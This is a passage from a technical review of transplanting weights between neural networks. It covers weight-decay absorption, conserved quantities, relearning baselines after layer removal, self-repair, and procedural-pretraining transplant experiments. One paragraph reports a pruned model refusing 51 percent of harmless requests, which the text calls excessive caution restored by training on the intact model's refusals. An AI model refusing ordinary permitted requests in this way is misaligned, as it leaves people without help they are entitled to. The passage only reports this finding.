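With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.001$, half of the function has moved after about 12,000 steps and nine-tenths after about 68,000. Deleting $w$ at the start would reduce the output to zero, while deleting it after 68,000 steps would reduce the output by only a tenth. This absorption can't be detected from the network's answers, because the output never falls below 0.999 during training.

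If someone removed the transplant before training, $b$ would learn the task from the same data in about 50 steps. By the definitions used here, the recipient would have relearned the function anyway, so the final behaviour can't be attributed to the donor. The model does show how a function moves, and that a working transplant can delay the recipient's own learning by thousands of steps because it leaves almost no error to learn from.

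### How far absorption goes

Complete absorption depends on the numbers chosen. If the right output is $2x$, the sum of squares is $2p+(2-p)^2$, which is smallest at $p=1$, so decay moves half of the function into $b$ and leaves the other half in the transplant. Decay also divides the function in an example from *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025), where three weights must add up to 3 and decay brings them all to 1 from any starting point. If one of them were a transplant that began with the whole 3, it would keep a third of the function. The paper presents this as a general pattern, in which a network first reaches zero error and then follows the steepest path to smaller weights that keeps the error at zero.

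Whether weight decay moves a function from one route to the other depends on how much weight each route needs. Kolb, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Weight Factorization*, show that decay on two weights in a row is equivalent, once they are equal in size, to a penalty on the absolute value of their product. If the recipient's own route also consists of two weights, $c$ and $d$, the total penalty is $2p + 2(1-p) = 2$ however the function is divided. Decay then favors no division over another, and when the weights within each route are equal, each route keeps its share.

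This case may be closer to that of a transformer, where the layers next to a transplanted one have the same design. Weight decay would move the transplanted layer's function into those layers only if they could perform it with smaller weights.

Some evidence from larger networks suggests that weight decay favours solutions that use smaller weights. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) studies networks that first memorise their training examples and much later learn the general rule. It attributes the change to weight decay, which strengthens the general solution because, with enough data, that solution produces the same output with smaller weights. By the same argument, weight decay might protect a transplant that performs a function with smaller weights than the recipient's own version, and could even move the function from the recipient's weights into the transplant.

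Weight decay isn't the only influence. In stochastic gradient descent, each step uses a small random batch of examples, and the noise moves weights even when the average error is as low as it can go. *Learning the identity* (2026) approximates the combined effect, for learning rate $\eta$ and decay coefficient $\gamma$, as a tendency to reduce

$$\mathcal{L} + \gamma\|\theta\|^2 + \frac{\eta}{4}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla \ell_{\mathcal{B}} + 2\gamma\theta\|^2$$

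where $\ell_{\mathcal{B}}$ is the loss on one batch and $\theta$ stands for the weights. In the model with $a$, $w$ and $b$, random errors in the labels make the average squared gradient proportional to $a^2+w^2+1$ when the output is right. This doesn't depend on $b$, so noise also pushes the function out of the transplant, even without decay. With two routes of equal length it again has no preference.

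### A behaviour that the training data never exercise

Suppose the donor's weights produce a behaviour, such as answering questions in a particular language, and affect the output only on inputs that never occur in the adaptation data. Their gradient is then always zero, so only weight decay changes them. Neither route has any error to correct, so the recipient can't absorb the behaviour.

AdamW multiplies each weight by $1-\eta\lambda$ at every step before adding the gradient's contribution. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay of 0.1, that factor is 0.999999. A weight with no gradient halves after

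$$n = \frac{\ln 2}{\eta\lambda} = \frac{0.693}{0.000001} \approx 693{,}000 \text{ steps}$$

After 10,000 steps, already a long fine-tuning run, the weight has lost 1 percent of its magnitude. A behaviour that depends on the product of two such weights halves twice as fast, after about 347,000 steps, but this is still far longer than most adaptation runs.

The learning rate usually changes during training, so the exact loss in a weight comes from multiplying the factors for all the steps. *Straight to Zero* (2025) warns against judging this loss from the learning rate at a single moment. If the rate falls steadily from 0.00001 to zero, its average is half the starting value, and the weight loses only about half as much over the run as it would at a constant 0.00001.

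The choice of optimiser matters even more. With the same decay added to the loss, plain Adam rescales each weight's gradient to roughly unit size, including the tiny gradient from decay. A weight of 0.02 would then lose about 0.00001 per step and shrink almost to zero within a few thousand steps.

### Shared weights

Most weights in a real network serve more than one behaviour. To see how sharing a weight matters, suppose the unexercised behaviour has its own transplanted weight $v$ but uses the same recipient weight $a$ as the trained task. The output is $awx$ on the training inputs and $avx$ on the others.

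The training data give $v$ no gradient, so without decay it keeps the donor's value, but training still moves $a$. In the run from $a=1$ and $w=3$, $a$ falls to 0.35, and the unexercised behaviour loses 65 percent of its strength although its own weight hasn't changed. In the run from $a=3$ and $w=1$, the behaviour loses 5 percent. Both runs give the same outputs on the training inputs throughout. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the behaviour in the first run halves after about 17,000 steps, about forty times sooner than decay would halve it.

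*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) gives a general estimate for the effect of a single step. If $U$ is the update computed from the new data, the loss on some other task changes by approximately

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{other}} \approx -\eta\, \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{other}} \cdot U$$

The product is a sum over all the weights, so a weight that the other task doesn't use adds nothing. A weight that both tasks use can help if their updates move it in the same direction, or harm if they move it in opposite directions. New data can therefore strengthen a behaviour even when they contain no examples of it. The method in *Collaborative Parameter Learning* skips each weight whose update would raise the other task's loss. This protects a known behaviour but requires examples of it, which an experimenter looking for unknown effects of a transplant may not have.

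In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) mixed questions from standard tests into the training text of a language model with 124 million weights, repeating some of them 144 times, and then continued training on clean text. The model's advantage on those questions always faded faster than expected from the weight decay factors alone. Stronger weight decay sped up the fading, but the model also forgot without it.

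They found the same forgetting in OLMo-7B, a partly trained model with 7 billion weights. Four repetitions of the test questions raised its accuracy by 17 points on average, and 25,000 further training steps removed 87 percent of that gain. The effect may differ in size for transplants, since a few repeated questions probably leave a weaker trace than a copied layer. But the result is good evidence that the figure of 693,000 steps, which describes weights that nothing else uses, is a poor estimate of how long an unexercised behaviour lasts in a real network.

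Bordt and colleagues also found that forgetting levelled off before it was complete when they trained the small model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens instead of new text. A transplant adapted on a small, repeated dataset may therefore keep more of the donor's unexercised behaviour than one adapted for the same number of steps on new text.

### Conserved quantities in full-size networks

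The small models leave out nonlinear units, normalisation and attention, and they have at most two routes from input to output. Most of the calculations also assume tiny training steps and no noise. Some of the results still hold in larger networks.

Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, worked out which quantities gradient flow conserves in the parts of modern networks. For a two-layer block of ReLU units, a common kind of artificial neuron, the squared size of a neuron's outgoing weights minus that of its incoming weights stays constant. This is $a^2-w^2$ again, once for every neuron. In an attention head with query, key, value and output matrices $Q$, $K$, $V$ and $O$, two matrix differences stay constant:

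$$QQ^\top - KK^\top, \qquad VV^\top - OO^\top$$

These laws hold when the block sits inside a deeper network with a residual stream, although the analysis leaves out normalisation layers.

These conservation laws matter most when a transplant separates a pair of weights that they link, for instance by copying a head's output matrix without its value matrix. The relative size of donor and recipient weights then limits how much each can change, as in the two-weight model. If the experimenter copies a complete head or MLP block, both members of each pair come from the donor, and the laws apply only within the transplant. Marcotte and colleagues prove that, in residual networks built from ReLU blocks, no such law links the last weights of one block to the first weights of the next. So no simple balance determines how much a transplanted module changes and how much its neighbours do.

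The laws also hold less exactly in practical training. With finite steps, the error in a conserved quantity can grow in proportion to the number of steps and the square of the step size. Weight decay shrinks the differences towards zero. In the two-weight model, it would eventually bring both runs to about $a = w = 1$, so the transplant that had fallen to 0.35 would grow back. The equations in *Neural Mechanics* (2020) account for weight decay and finite steps but not for the noise from random batches. Their predictions still closely match the training of VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier, even though that training includes the noise.

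Adam changes these results more. Marcotte and colleagues analysed a simplified version that moves every weight at the same speed and uses only the sign of its gradient. They found no conserved quantities in two-layer linear networks of ordinary size. With just two weights, $|a|-|w|$ stays constant, and both magnitudes fall by 0.59 in either run. The transplanted weight therefore loses 20 percent of its value if it started at 3 and 59 percent if it started at 1. This difference is smaller than under gradient flow.

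Normalisation can also cancel a change in size. If every contribution to the residual stream shrinks by the same factor, the normalisation before the output removes the effect of the shrinkage. Weight decay then weakens a behaviour that training doesn't exercise only to the extent that the behaviour's weights shrink relative to the others.

### Does fine-tuning reuse features or replace them?

Theorists distinguish lazy training, in which the network fits new data by recombining features it already has, from rich training, in which the features change. A transplant's function should be more likely to survive lazy training, but which kind occurs depends on more than the donor's skill.

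Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, analysed a network that gives each input feature its own pair of weights. They trained it on one task, reset the output weights and trained it on a second. Among all the solutions that fit the second task, training picks the one with the lowest cost, and the cost depends on the scale of the weights at the very start. In one lazy limit it is

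$$\sum_i \frac{\beta_{\text{new},i}^2}{|\beta_{\text{old},i}|}$$

where $\beta_{\text{old},i}$ and $\beta_{\text{new},i}$ are the strengths of feature $i$ in the two tasks. A feature that was four times as strong in the first task costs a quarter as much to use in the second, so training prefers to reuse it. In the rich limit the cost is $\sum_i |\beta_{\text{new},i}|$, and the first task has no influence. Anguita and colleagues prove that no setting combines the strongest reuse with the strongest tendency to select a few useful features, though intermediate settings have some of both.

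In this model, the relative scale of the two layers doesn't affect which function the first task teaches, but it does affect how later training adapts that function. Two donors could therefore behave identically when copied but respond differently to the same further training. Experiments on image classifiers support part of this. After training on 98 image classes, networks whose earlier layers had started with unusually small weights learned to tell two new classes apart more accurately. None of these experiments transplanted weights between networks.

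Measurements on language models suggest that ordinary fine-tuning is often close to lazy. A standard test of laziness is whether the neural tangent kernel stays nearly constant during training. This kernel describes how a training step on one example changes the output on another. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) compares the kernel before and during the fine-tuning of an 8-billion-weight Llama model on financial text. The similarity stayed at about 0.998 to 0.999, out of a maximum of 1, through 50 passes over the data. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on answers a program can check changed a model's features less than fine-tuning on written examples did.

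However, high kernel similarity doesn't show that a transplant has kept its weights. In the two-weight model, the kernel for inputs $x_i$ and $x_j$ is $(a^2+w^2)\,x_i x_j$. Training changes only the factor $a^2+w^2$, which the usual similarity score ignores, so the score is exactly 1 in both runs, including the one that overwrites 65 percent of the transplanted weight. The measurements also come from intact models that already worked well. A network with a badly fitting transplant starts with much larger errors, and its weights may have to move further.

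An experimenter can push training towards the lazy regime by replacing ordinary weight decay with a penalty on distance from the starting weights, as *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes. In the model with the bypass $b$, the network would then stay at its starting point, $a = w = 1$ and $b = 0$, because the error and the penalty are both zero there. An unexercised weight would stay at the donor's value instead of shrinking. The penalty would also slow changes to shared weights, but it wouldn't prevent them where the new task requires them.

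## What a recipient relearns without a donor

The small models in the previous section showed that training can rebuild a function in the recipient's own weights. A transplant earns credit only for what goes beyond such rebuilding. If $B_T(t)$ is the transplant network's score after $t$ steps, and $B_C(t)$ is the score of a control with the same training but without the donor's weights, the effect after adaptation is

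$$B_T(t) - B_C(t)$$

Researchers in several lines of work have measured something close to $B_C(t)$, usually for other reasons. They randomised or removed part of a trained network, trained what was left, and recorded how much performance came back.

### Random layers in BERT

Tamkin, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models*, kept the first $k$ layers of the 12-layer model BERT, reset the layers above them to random weights, and fine-tuned the whole network on a classification task. They call this partial reinitialisation. They did this for every $k$ from 0 to 12 and always kept the pretrained word embeddings. The tasks were SST-2, QNLI and CoLA, where the model judges whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. They trained on 500, 5,000 or 50,000 examples, except on CoLA, which has too few examples for the largest size.

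With a large training set, the early layers provided more of the benefit of pretraining. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that enough data lets the network learn a substitute for the pretrained middle and later layers. With 500 examples, keeping only the early layers helped much less, and the network seemed to rely on the later layers as they were. SST-2 was an exception at this size. More data therefore makes the later pretrained layers easier to replace, but it can make the early ones more useful, because training can then build on them.

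Randomising just one of BERT's twelve layers had little effect on the fine-tuned score, except for the first layer on CoLA. If someone copied a donor's layer into BERT, fine-tuned the whole network on one of these tasks and got a normal score, that would be almost no evidence that the donor's weights had helped, because a layer of random weights would have done about as well.

The scale of the weights explained much of the donor's benefit in the medical networks of Raghu and colleagues, but it can't explain the benefit in BERT. When Tamkin and colleagues shuffled the order of the pretrained layers before fine-tuning, the average score fell to not much above that of a network with random layers. Each layer kept its trained weights but no longer received the input it had learned to process.

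### Why probing did not predict a layer's value

Tamkin and colleagues also froze BERT and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the activations of each layer. A probe's accuracy measures how well a simple classifier can predict the answer from a layer before fine-tuning. Probe accuracy was close to chance for the first six layers on all three tasks. Yet keeping those layers and randomising the rest gave large gains after fine-tuning.

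A layer can do necessary work without making the answer easy to read from its activations. For example, an early layer might identify which noun an adjective describes. This information alone doesn't show whether a film review is favourable, but it can make it much easier for later layers to learn to classify reviews. The probe tests only the activations before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning can change how the rest of the network uses them.

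With 500 examples, the fine-tuned scores followed the probing scores much more closely. Tamkin and colleagues think this may be because a network can make few useful updates before it overfits so little data, and so stays close to the frozen model. A probe is therefore a better guide to how useful a layer is when little training follows.

Pretrained layers can be worse than random ones. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) reports that wav2vec 2.0, a speech model, made fewer transcription errors when its last one to three layers were randomised before fine-tuning than when they were kept. The improvement was largest when the model was fine-tuned on only ten minutes of speech. A donor's layer that beats the recipient's own layer might therefore still be no better than a random one.

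### Where a removed concept reappears

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, removed neurons instead of whole layers. They fine-tuned small language models to label the names of people, places and organisations in news text. They ranked the neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained each model on the same task. As a control, they removed a random half of the neurons from one model, DistilGPT2. The table gives F1 scores for all kinds of names.

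| Model and neurons removed | Original | After removal | After 2 passes through the data | After 8 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-related half | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-related half | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random half | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT recovered almost completely in two passes, but the data contained labelled place names, so the model could have learned the task from scratch. The original model needed only three passes to learn it. The fast recovery is therefore weak evidence that any of the old knowledge survived the removal.

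Lo and colleagues see the slower return to the original score after random removal as a sign that rapid recovery is specific to concept neurons. The table only weakly supports this. Random removal did more damage, so the model had further to recover, and it gained more in the first two passes (0.111, compared with 0.069). The ranking also probably did not find the neurons DistilGPT2 most needed, since removing random ones hurt it more. DistilGPT2 ended above its original score, which suggests that the undamaged model would also have improved with eight more passes.

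The retrained DistilBERT represented place names in different layers than the original had. Before the removal, the last layer had the largest share of strongly place-related neurons, 22 percent. After retraining, its share was 9 percent and the fourth layer had the largest, at 20 percent. Neurons that took on place names had often responded to related words. One that had responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" later responded to "Maltese" and "Damascus" as well. Lo and colleagues warn that the link between a neuron's old and new roles is uncertain. Their measure identifies neurons that respond to place names, but these may not be the neurons that produce the labels.

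A network can relearn a function in the same place as before. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) describes a language model that learned to continue a range of years with a later year, then lost this ability through fine-tuning on corrupted examples. After three passes through clean data, the original attention heads had regained their roles. The corrupted fine-tuning had changed the weights without deleting them, so remnants of the old solution may have helped the model return to it. Still, finding a function in its original place after training doesn't prove that it was there throughout.

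### Removing whole layers and training briefly

Engineers sometimes shrink language models by deleting whole layers and then briefly training what remains, a step they call healing. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Breaks and What Comes Back* on four models of 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights, with training data spread evenly over six kinds of task. The table shows how much of the intact model's score each shortened model kept on calling external tools correctly and on solving school mathematics problems.

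| Model (layers removed) | Tool calls, before training | After 1 million tokens | After 4.48 million | Mathematics, before training | After 1 million tokens | After 4.48 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (2 of 16) | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (7 of 28) | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B (4 of 24) | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
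| OLMo-2-1B (2 of 16) | 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.37 |

Tool calling and mathematics looked equally lost right after the removal. Tool calling then returned quickly in most of the models, while mathematics returned slowly and only in part. Some of the early failure came from formatting. The shortened Llama model wrote a readable tool call for only 6 percent of the prompts, and a model can relearn a format from few examples.

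Removing layers from Llama cut its score for writing correctly structured data to 0.06 times the original. After training on 1 million tokens, the score rose to 1.49 times the original, so in this case training clearly taught the model more than the removal had destroyed.

The training data also affected which behaviours came back. The intact Qwen model refused 97 percent of unsafe requests, but also 51 percent of harmless ones. Training that included the intact model's refusals brought back this excessive caution, and the retrained model refused 59 percent of harmless requests. When the training data contained no refusals, it refused 50 percent of unsafe requests and 6 percent of harmless ones. Dhoka and colleagues drew all their training answers from the intact model and chose prompts close to the tests, so recovery may be weaker on other material. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative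 Reasoning* (2026) also reports that training on self-generated answers raised classification scores by 25.9 points more than training on a standard instruction dataset alone. Reasoning tasks that require written answers recovered less.

A control needs as much training as the transplant, because short runs can lead researchers to badly underestimate how much a network will relearn. Dhoka and colleagues used runs of up to 300,000 tokens to estimate that mathematics would level off at 0.10 of the original score for Qwen and 0.04 for SmolLM2. With longer training, the models reached 0.29 and 0.34.

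The choice of baseline also matters, because the same additional training might improve the intact model too. Suppose it lowers the intact model's perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, from 20 to 15. A shortened model that reached 20 after training would appear fully recovered compared with the original intact model, but its perplexity would be 5 points higher than the equally trained intact model's.

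A general score can also recover while particular abilities don't. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) reports that brief training after removing layers brought next-token prediction error close to that of the intact models. Question-answering scores still dropped sharply once enough layers were gone.

Some of the recovery comes from repairing the join rather than from relearning. When a layer is deleted, the next one receives activations unlike those it was trained on. In *Ghosted Layers*, Yun, Jo and colleagues (2026) bridged the gap with a linear map calculated from a small set of examples, without gradient training, and recovered part of the lost performance. Dhoka and colleagues found that a simpler linear patch restored some tool calling, but on every model it did clearly worse than training. A linear map can both correct the mismatch and reproduce part of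 what the missing layers computed, so the performance it recovers doesn't measure damage at the join alone.

### New blocks that learn from the old ones

In *Exploring Diffusion Transformer Designs via Grafting*, Chandrasegaran, Poli and colleagues (2025) replaced all 28 attention blocks of an image generator with randomly initialized blocks of the same design. They call this grafting, although it copies no weights from a donor. They first used 8,000 pictures to train each new block separately to reproduce the output of the block it replaced, and then fine-tuned the whole network. They measured quality by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures; lower is better.

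The original generator scored 2.27. With random attention blocks, it scored 289.23. Training the blocks separately lowered the score to 16.78, and then fine-tuning on 10 percent of the original training data lowered it to 2.49. Replacing all the MLP blocks instead gave a score of 314.72 before training and 2.54 after both stages.

The new blocks contained none of the old weights, but they learned from the old blocks' outputs. A network can therefore learn a donor's function from data the donor generated. If experimenters adapt a transplant on the donor's answers, a control without the donor's weights may learn the same behaviour from those answers.

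Recovery on this scale also requires blocks that can compute the missing function. Chandrasegaran and colleagues replaced all the attention blocks with several kinds of block that need less computation, including some that combine information only from nearby parts of the picture, and the same procedure failed to restore good pictures.

### Compensation without any training

Removing a part of a network can lower its score less than expected, even before any weight has changed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that disabling one attention layer of a language model changed another layer's output in a way that made up for some of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found such compensation in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts. Part of it came from the final normalisation step, which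 rescales whatever remains in the residual stream.

The later parts may be doing what they always do. Suppose one neuron adds 4 to the score of the right answer, and a later neuron reads this signal and subtracts half of it, for a net contribution of 2. Deleting the first neuron leaves the later one with nothing to subtract, so the score falls by 2 instead of 4. The later neuron follows the same rule as before, even though it appears to have compensated.

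Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this explains most self-repair. They changed the strength $\lambda$ of an important signal gradually, where 1 is its normal strength and 0 removes it, and measured the contribution $E$ of later parts:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

In the example above, "own" is 0 and $\gamma$ is −2. A backup that switched on only after serious damage would give a bend instead of a straight line. Across four language models, 68 of the 81 later directions tested followed the straight line. In 52 of them $\gamma$ was negative, so they opposed the signal even in the undamaged model. The evidence comes mainly from one true-or-false task.

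Other measurements suggest that the amount and source of compensation vary. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports 0.97 logits of repair in GPT-2 XL after the removal of ten heads. Weaker suppression and normalisation account for some of this, but 0.51 logits came from the combined response of other heads and MLP blocks. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), backup heads became visible only when the experimenters removed the heads they back up, and not when they removed other heads that caused similar damage. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports no strong backup circuit in any of four models.

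This compensation is already part of $B(0)$, so $B(t) - B(0)$ measures the change that came with training. Compensation within a single run ends as soon as someone restores the original part, whereas absorption changes the recipient's weights and can persist after the part is restored.

### What a recovered score leaves open

Training can erase the evidence of which layers mattered. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of LLaMA3-8B, choosing the layers in different ways. The intact model averaged 70.0 percent on eight tests. Without further training, the reduced model averaged 67.5 percent when they chose layers by the measured loss of accuracy, and 59.5 percent when they chose the layers that changed the direction of their input least.

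After fine-tuning, the two methods scored 60.5 and 59.6 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, and removing random layers was competitive. When Hinostroza and colleagues removed half the layers, the choice of layers mattered again. The two methods scored 42.2 and 31.2 after training, and random removal scored 20.5. The researchers picked the best training pass using the test data, which probably inflates all of these scores somewhat.

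The scores before training show that the layers contributed very differently. If we saw only the trained scores for the smaller removal, we might conclude that it hardly matters which layers a model loses. A recovered score proves that the remaining network could supply the function after that training. The removed part may have supplied it before the removal, with other layers learning to replace it, or the other layers may have supplied it all along and the removal only disrupted their input.

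The same uncertainty applies when experimenters add a part. Suppose a recipient scores 40 percent on a task, and 90 percent after it receives a donor's layer and further training. If the same recipient with a fresh random layer reaches 86 percent after the same training, the donor's weights account for only 4 points of the 50-point gain.

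## Transplanting attention or MLP layers and then training the whole model

In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) copied all the attention layers or all the MLP layers of a donor into a new network, then trained the whole network on a new task. The donors had been trained on procedural data, which a short program generates by following a fixed rule, and never on text. The control network started from entirely random weights and had the same training on the new task, so the difference between the two networks is the transplant's effect after adaptation.

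### Copying one kind of layer

Each donor learned one rule. In SET, the network repeats a row of random symbols without duplicates, so 1 2 2 becomes 1 2. In IDENTITY, it copies the row exactly, and in STACK, it outputs what remains on a pile after a series of additions and removals. In Dyck, it predicts strings of correctly nested brackets. ECA is a cellular automaton, a row of zeros and ones in which each cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its neighbours.

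Most of the networks were tiny. They had two layers with four attention heads each, and represented each token with 16 numbers. For a partial transplant, Shinnick and colleagues copied either the attention weights or the MLP weights and set all the other weights, including the embeddings, to random values. They then trained all the weights for 10,000 steps and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. A score measured before this training would have meant little, because even a perfect attention layer can't do much when the embeddings and MLPs are random.

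The largest effects appeared on a recall task. The network reads 30 marker-value pairs, then one of the markers again, and must output that marker's value. Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, repeated these results and added more rules, including REVERSE, where the correct output is the row of symbols in reverse order. The table gives the mean accuracy in percent and the standard deviation across the ten seeds. Networks with no pretraining scored 11.3 ± 0.4.

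| Donor's rule | Everything copied | Attention only | MLPs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SET | 18.9 ± 26.6 | 88.9 ± 27.1 | 8.3 ± 0.7 |
| IDENTITY | 18.8 ± 14.3 | 99.0 ± 1.7 | 7.0 ± 0.9 |
| STACK | 55.2 ± 39.3 | 98.9 ± 0.8 | 7.1 ± 0.6 |
| REVERSE | 33.3 ± 22.4 | 98.6 ± 0.8 | 7.3 ± 1.2 |
| Dyck, four kinds of bracket | 98.3 ± 1.1 | 11.6 ± 0.5 | 8.7 ± 0.5 |
| ECA | 10.5 ± 0.5 | 11.6 ± 1.0 | 8.7 ± 1.0 |

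Copying the complete SET donor raised the score less than 8 points above that of a random start, while copying only its attention layers raised it almost 78 points. Shinnick and colleagues conclude that the attention layers hold structure useful for the new task and the MLPs hold structure specific to the old one.

The large spreads suggest that each run either succeeded or failed. If nine of ten runs score $x$ and one scores $y$, the standard deviation is $|x-y|/\sqrt{10}$. For SET's attention layers, this gives nine runs at about 97.5 percent and one at about 12, the same as from a random start. Two equally bad failures would require the other eight runs to exceed 100 percent. The same calculation for the complete SET donor gives one run near 95 percent and nine near 10.5. These scores are reconstructed from the published averages, but they fit them well.

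If this is right, copying only the attention layers mainly increased the number of runs that found a solution within 10,000 steps. Runs from a random start might also find one with more training, in which case the donor's weights would have just sped up training. The number of steps each run needs to reach a score of, say, 90 percent would be more informative than the average score at a single step.

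### Why the benefit is hard to locate

If the attention layers and the MLPs each made a separate contribution, the gains from copying them one at a time would add up to the gain from copying everything. The departure from this sum is

$$I = B_{\text{all}} - B_{\text{attention}} - B_{\text{MLP}} + B_{\text{random}}$$

For SET, $I$ is 18.9 − 88.9 − 8.3 + 11.3, or −67 points. For the Dyck donor it is +89. The complete Dyck donor nearly solves the recall task, but neither its attention layers nor its MLPs help at all alone, so we can't say that the useful structure is in its attention layers.

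The embeddings also differed between the treatments, which may be part of the explanation. The donor's symbols don't correspond to those of the recall task, so Shinnick and colleagues gave every token in a complete copy the same starting embedding, the average of the donor's embeddings. Tokens in the attention-only networks started with different random embeddings. Recall depends on telling tokens apart, so identical embeddings may have held back some of the complete copies. But they don't make the task impossible, because the complete copy of the Dyck donor succeeded with them.

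Networks also have position embeddings, which mark each token's place in the sequence. Shinnick and colleagues copied these when the donor had trained on long enough sequences. The recall task needs 61 tokens. The Dyck donors had trained on sequences of 128 tokens, but the SET, IDENTITY and STACK donors had trained on inputs of at most 20 symbols. The Dyck donor's success may therefore depend on position embeddings that the attention-only network lacked. Copying the Dyck donor's attention layers and position embeddings into a network with random MLPs would test this.

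The evidence that some rules put useful structure in the MLPs is weak for these small networks. Shinnick and colleagues point to reversed addition, where the network adds two ten-digit numbers written backwards, so that it can carry from left to right. On this task, MLP-only transplants usually scored higher than attention-only ones. But none of the nine donors' MLPs beat a random start, which scored 76.4 percent. The MLP-only transplants looked good mostly because the same donors' attention layers did harm. Across the 36 combinations of donor and task that Jiang and colleagues list, the largest gain from copying only the MLPs was 5.9 points, with a spread of 12.2 across seeds.

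### Attention from one donor, MLPs from another

Shinnick and colleagues also built a network with attention layers from the SET donor and MLPs from the ECA donor, then trained the whole network on each task. The table compares it with networks that received fewer transplanted weights.

| Starting weights | Recall | Addition | Reversed addition | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.3 ± 0.4 | 59.1 ± 7.0 | 76.4 ± 23.2 | 82.7 ± 11.6 |
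| SET attention | 88.9 ± 27.1 | 81.1 ± 12.2 | 54.4 ± 10.4 | 98.1 ± 2.8 |
| ECA MLPs | 8.7 ± 1.0 | 63.1 ± 14.4 | 70.5 ± 31.6 | 77.1 ± 8.1 |
| SET attention and ECA MLPs | 94.4 ± 2.5 | 80.3 ± 13.9 | 82.9 ± 16.9 | 99.4 ± 0.2 |

The combined network does well on all four tasks, so it is a good starting point. Jiang and colleagues make the stronger claim that the two donors' effects are additive.

It is unclear whether the second donor helps on recall. The rise from 88.9 to 94.4 percent seems to come from avoiding one failed run in ten, which could easily be luck. By the earlier calculation, the successful runs with SET attention alone averaged about 97.5 percent, slightly more than the combined network.

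The ECA MLPs made a clear difference only on reversed addition, where they raised the score from 54.4 to 82.9 percent. SET's attention layers had lowered the score well below that of a random start, and the combined network is not clearly better than a random start, given the spread in scores. The ECA MLPs may therefore have offset the harm without contributing anything they had learned about cellular automata. Shuffling the values within each ECA matrix before copying it would test this. If shuffled MLPs raised the score equally well, the improvement would come from the scale of the weights.

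### Shuffling the weights and adding noise

Shinnick and colleagues ran this kind of control on single donors. They took the best transplant for each task and shuffled the weights within each layer, which keeps the distribution of values but destroys their arrangement. In separate runs, they added increasing amounts of random noise to the weights. They then trained the networks as before.

| Treatment of the donor's weights | Recall | Addition | Reversed addition | Sorting |
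|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9 ± 0.8 | 87.8 ± 4.2 | 90.1 ± 5.9 | 98.7 ± 0.3 |
| Shuffled | 17.2 ± 12.7 | 61.0 ± 9.1 | 82.9 ± 23.5 | 94.2 ± 4.2 |
| Noise of 0.01 | 98.6 ± 1.7 | 77.6 ± 20.1 | 74.0 ± 21.0 | 96.0 ± 7.6 |
| Noise of 0.05 | 50.8 ± 30.5 | 62.1 ± 13.3 | 91.0 ± 15.7 | 71.9 ± 26.1 |
| Noise of 0.10 | 32.9 ± 6.1 | 56.4 ± 7.4 | 83.6 ± 21.5 | 37.9 ± 5.8 |
| Random start | 11.3 ± 0.4 | 59.1 ± 7.0 | 76.4 ± 23.2 | 82.7 ± 11.6 |

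On recall and addition, shuffled weights kept only about 7 percent of the donor's advantage over a random start, so the scale of the weights explains little of the benefit on these tasks. But on sorting, they kept about 72 percent. On reversed addition they kept roughly half, but the runs vary so much that the donor's advantage is uncertain.

The results with noise are harder to interpret. With the largest noise, sorting accuracy fell to 37.9 percent, compared with 82.7 percent from a random start. A random start has nothing from the donor, so noise does more than erase what the donor learned. It also makes the weights larger, which may slow or destabilise training. On reversed addition, noise of 0.05 did not change the score.

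To control for the donor's extra training, Jiang and colleagues pretrained donors on the same procedural sequences with the symbols in random order. The best recall donor then gave 10.3 percent, about the same as a random start, so training on those symbols without the rule isn't enough.

They also considered whether the donor helps simply by making attention more selective. They measured this by the entropy of a head's attention weights $p_i$, the shares of attention it gives to each token:

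$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

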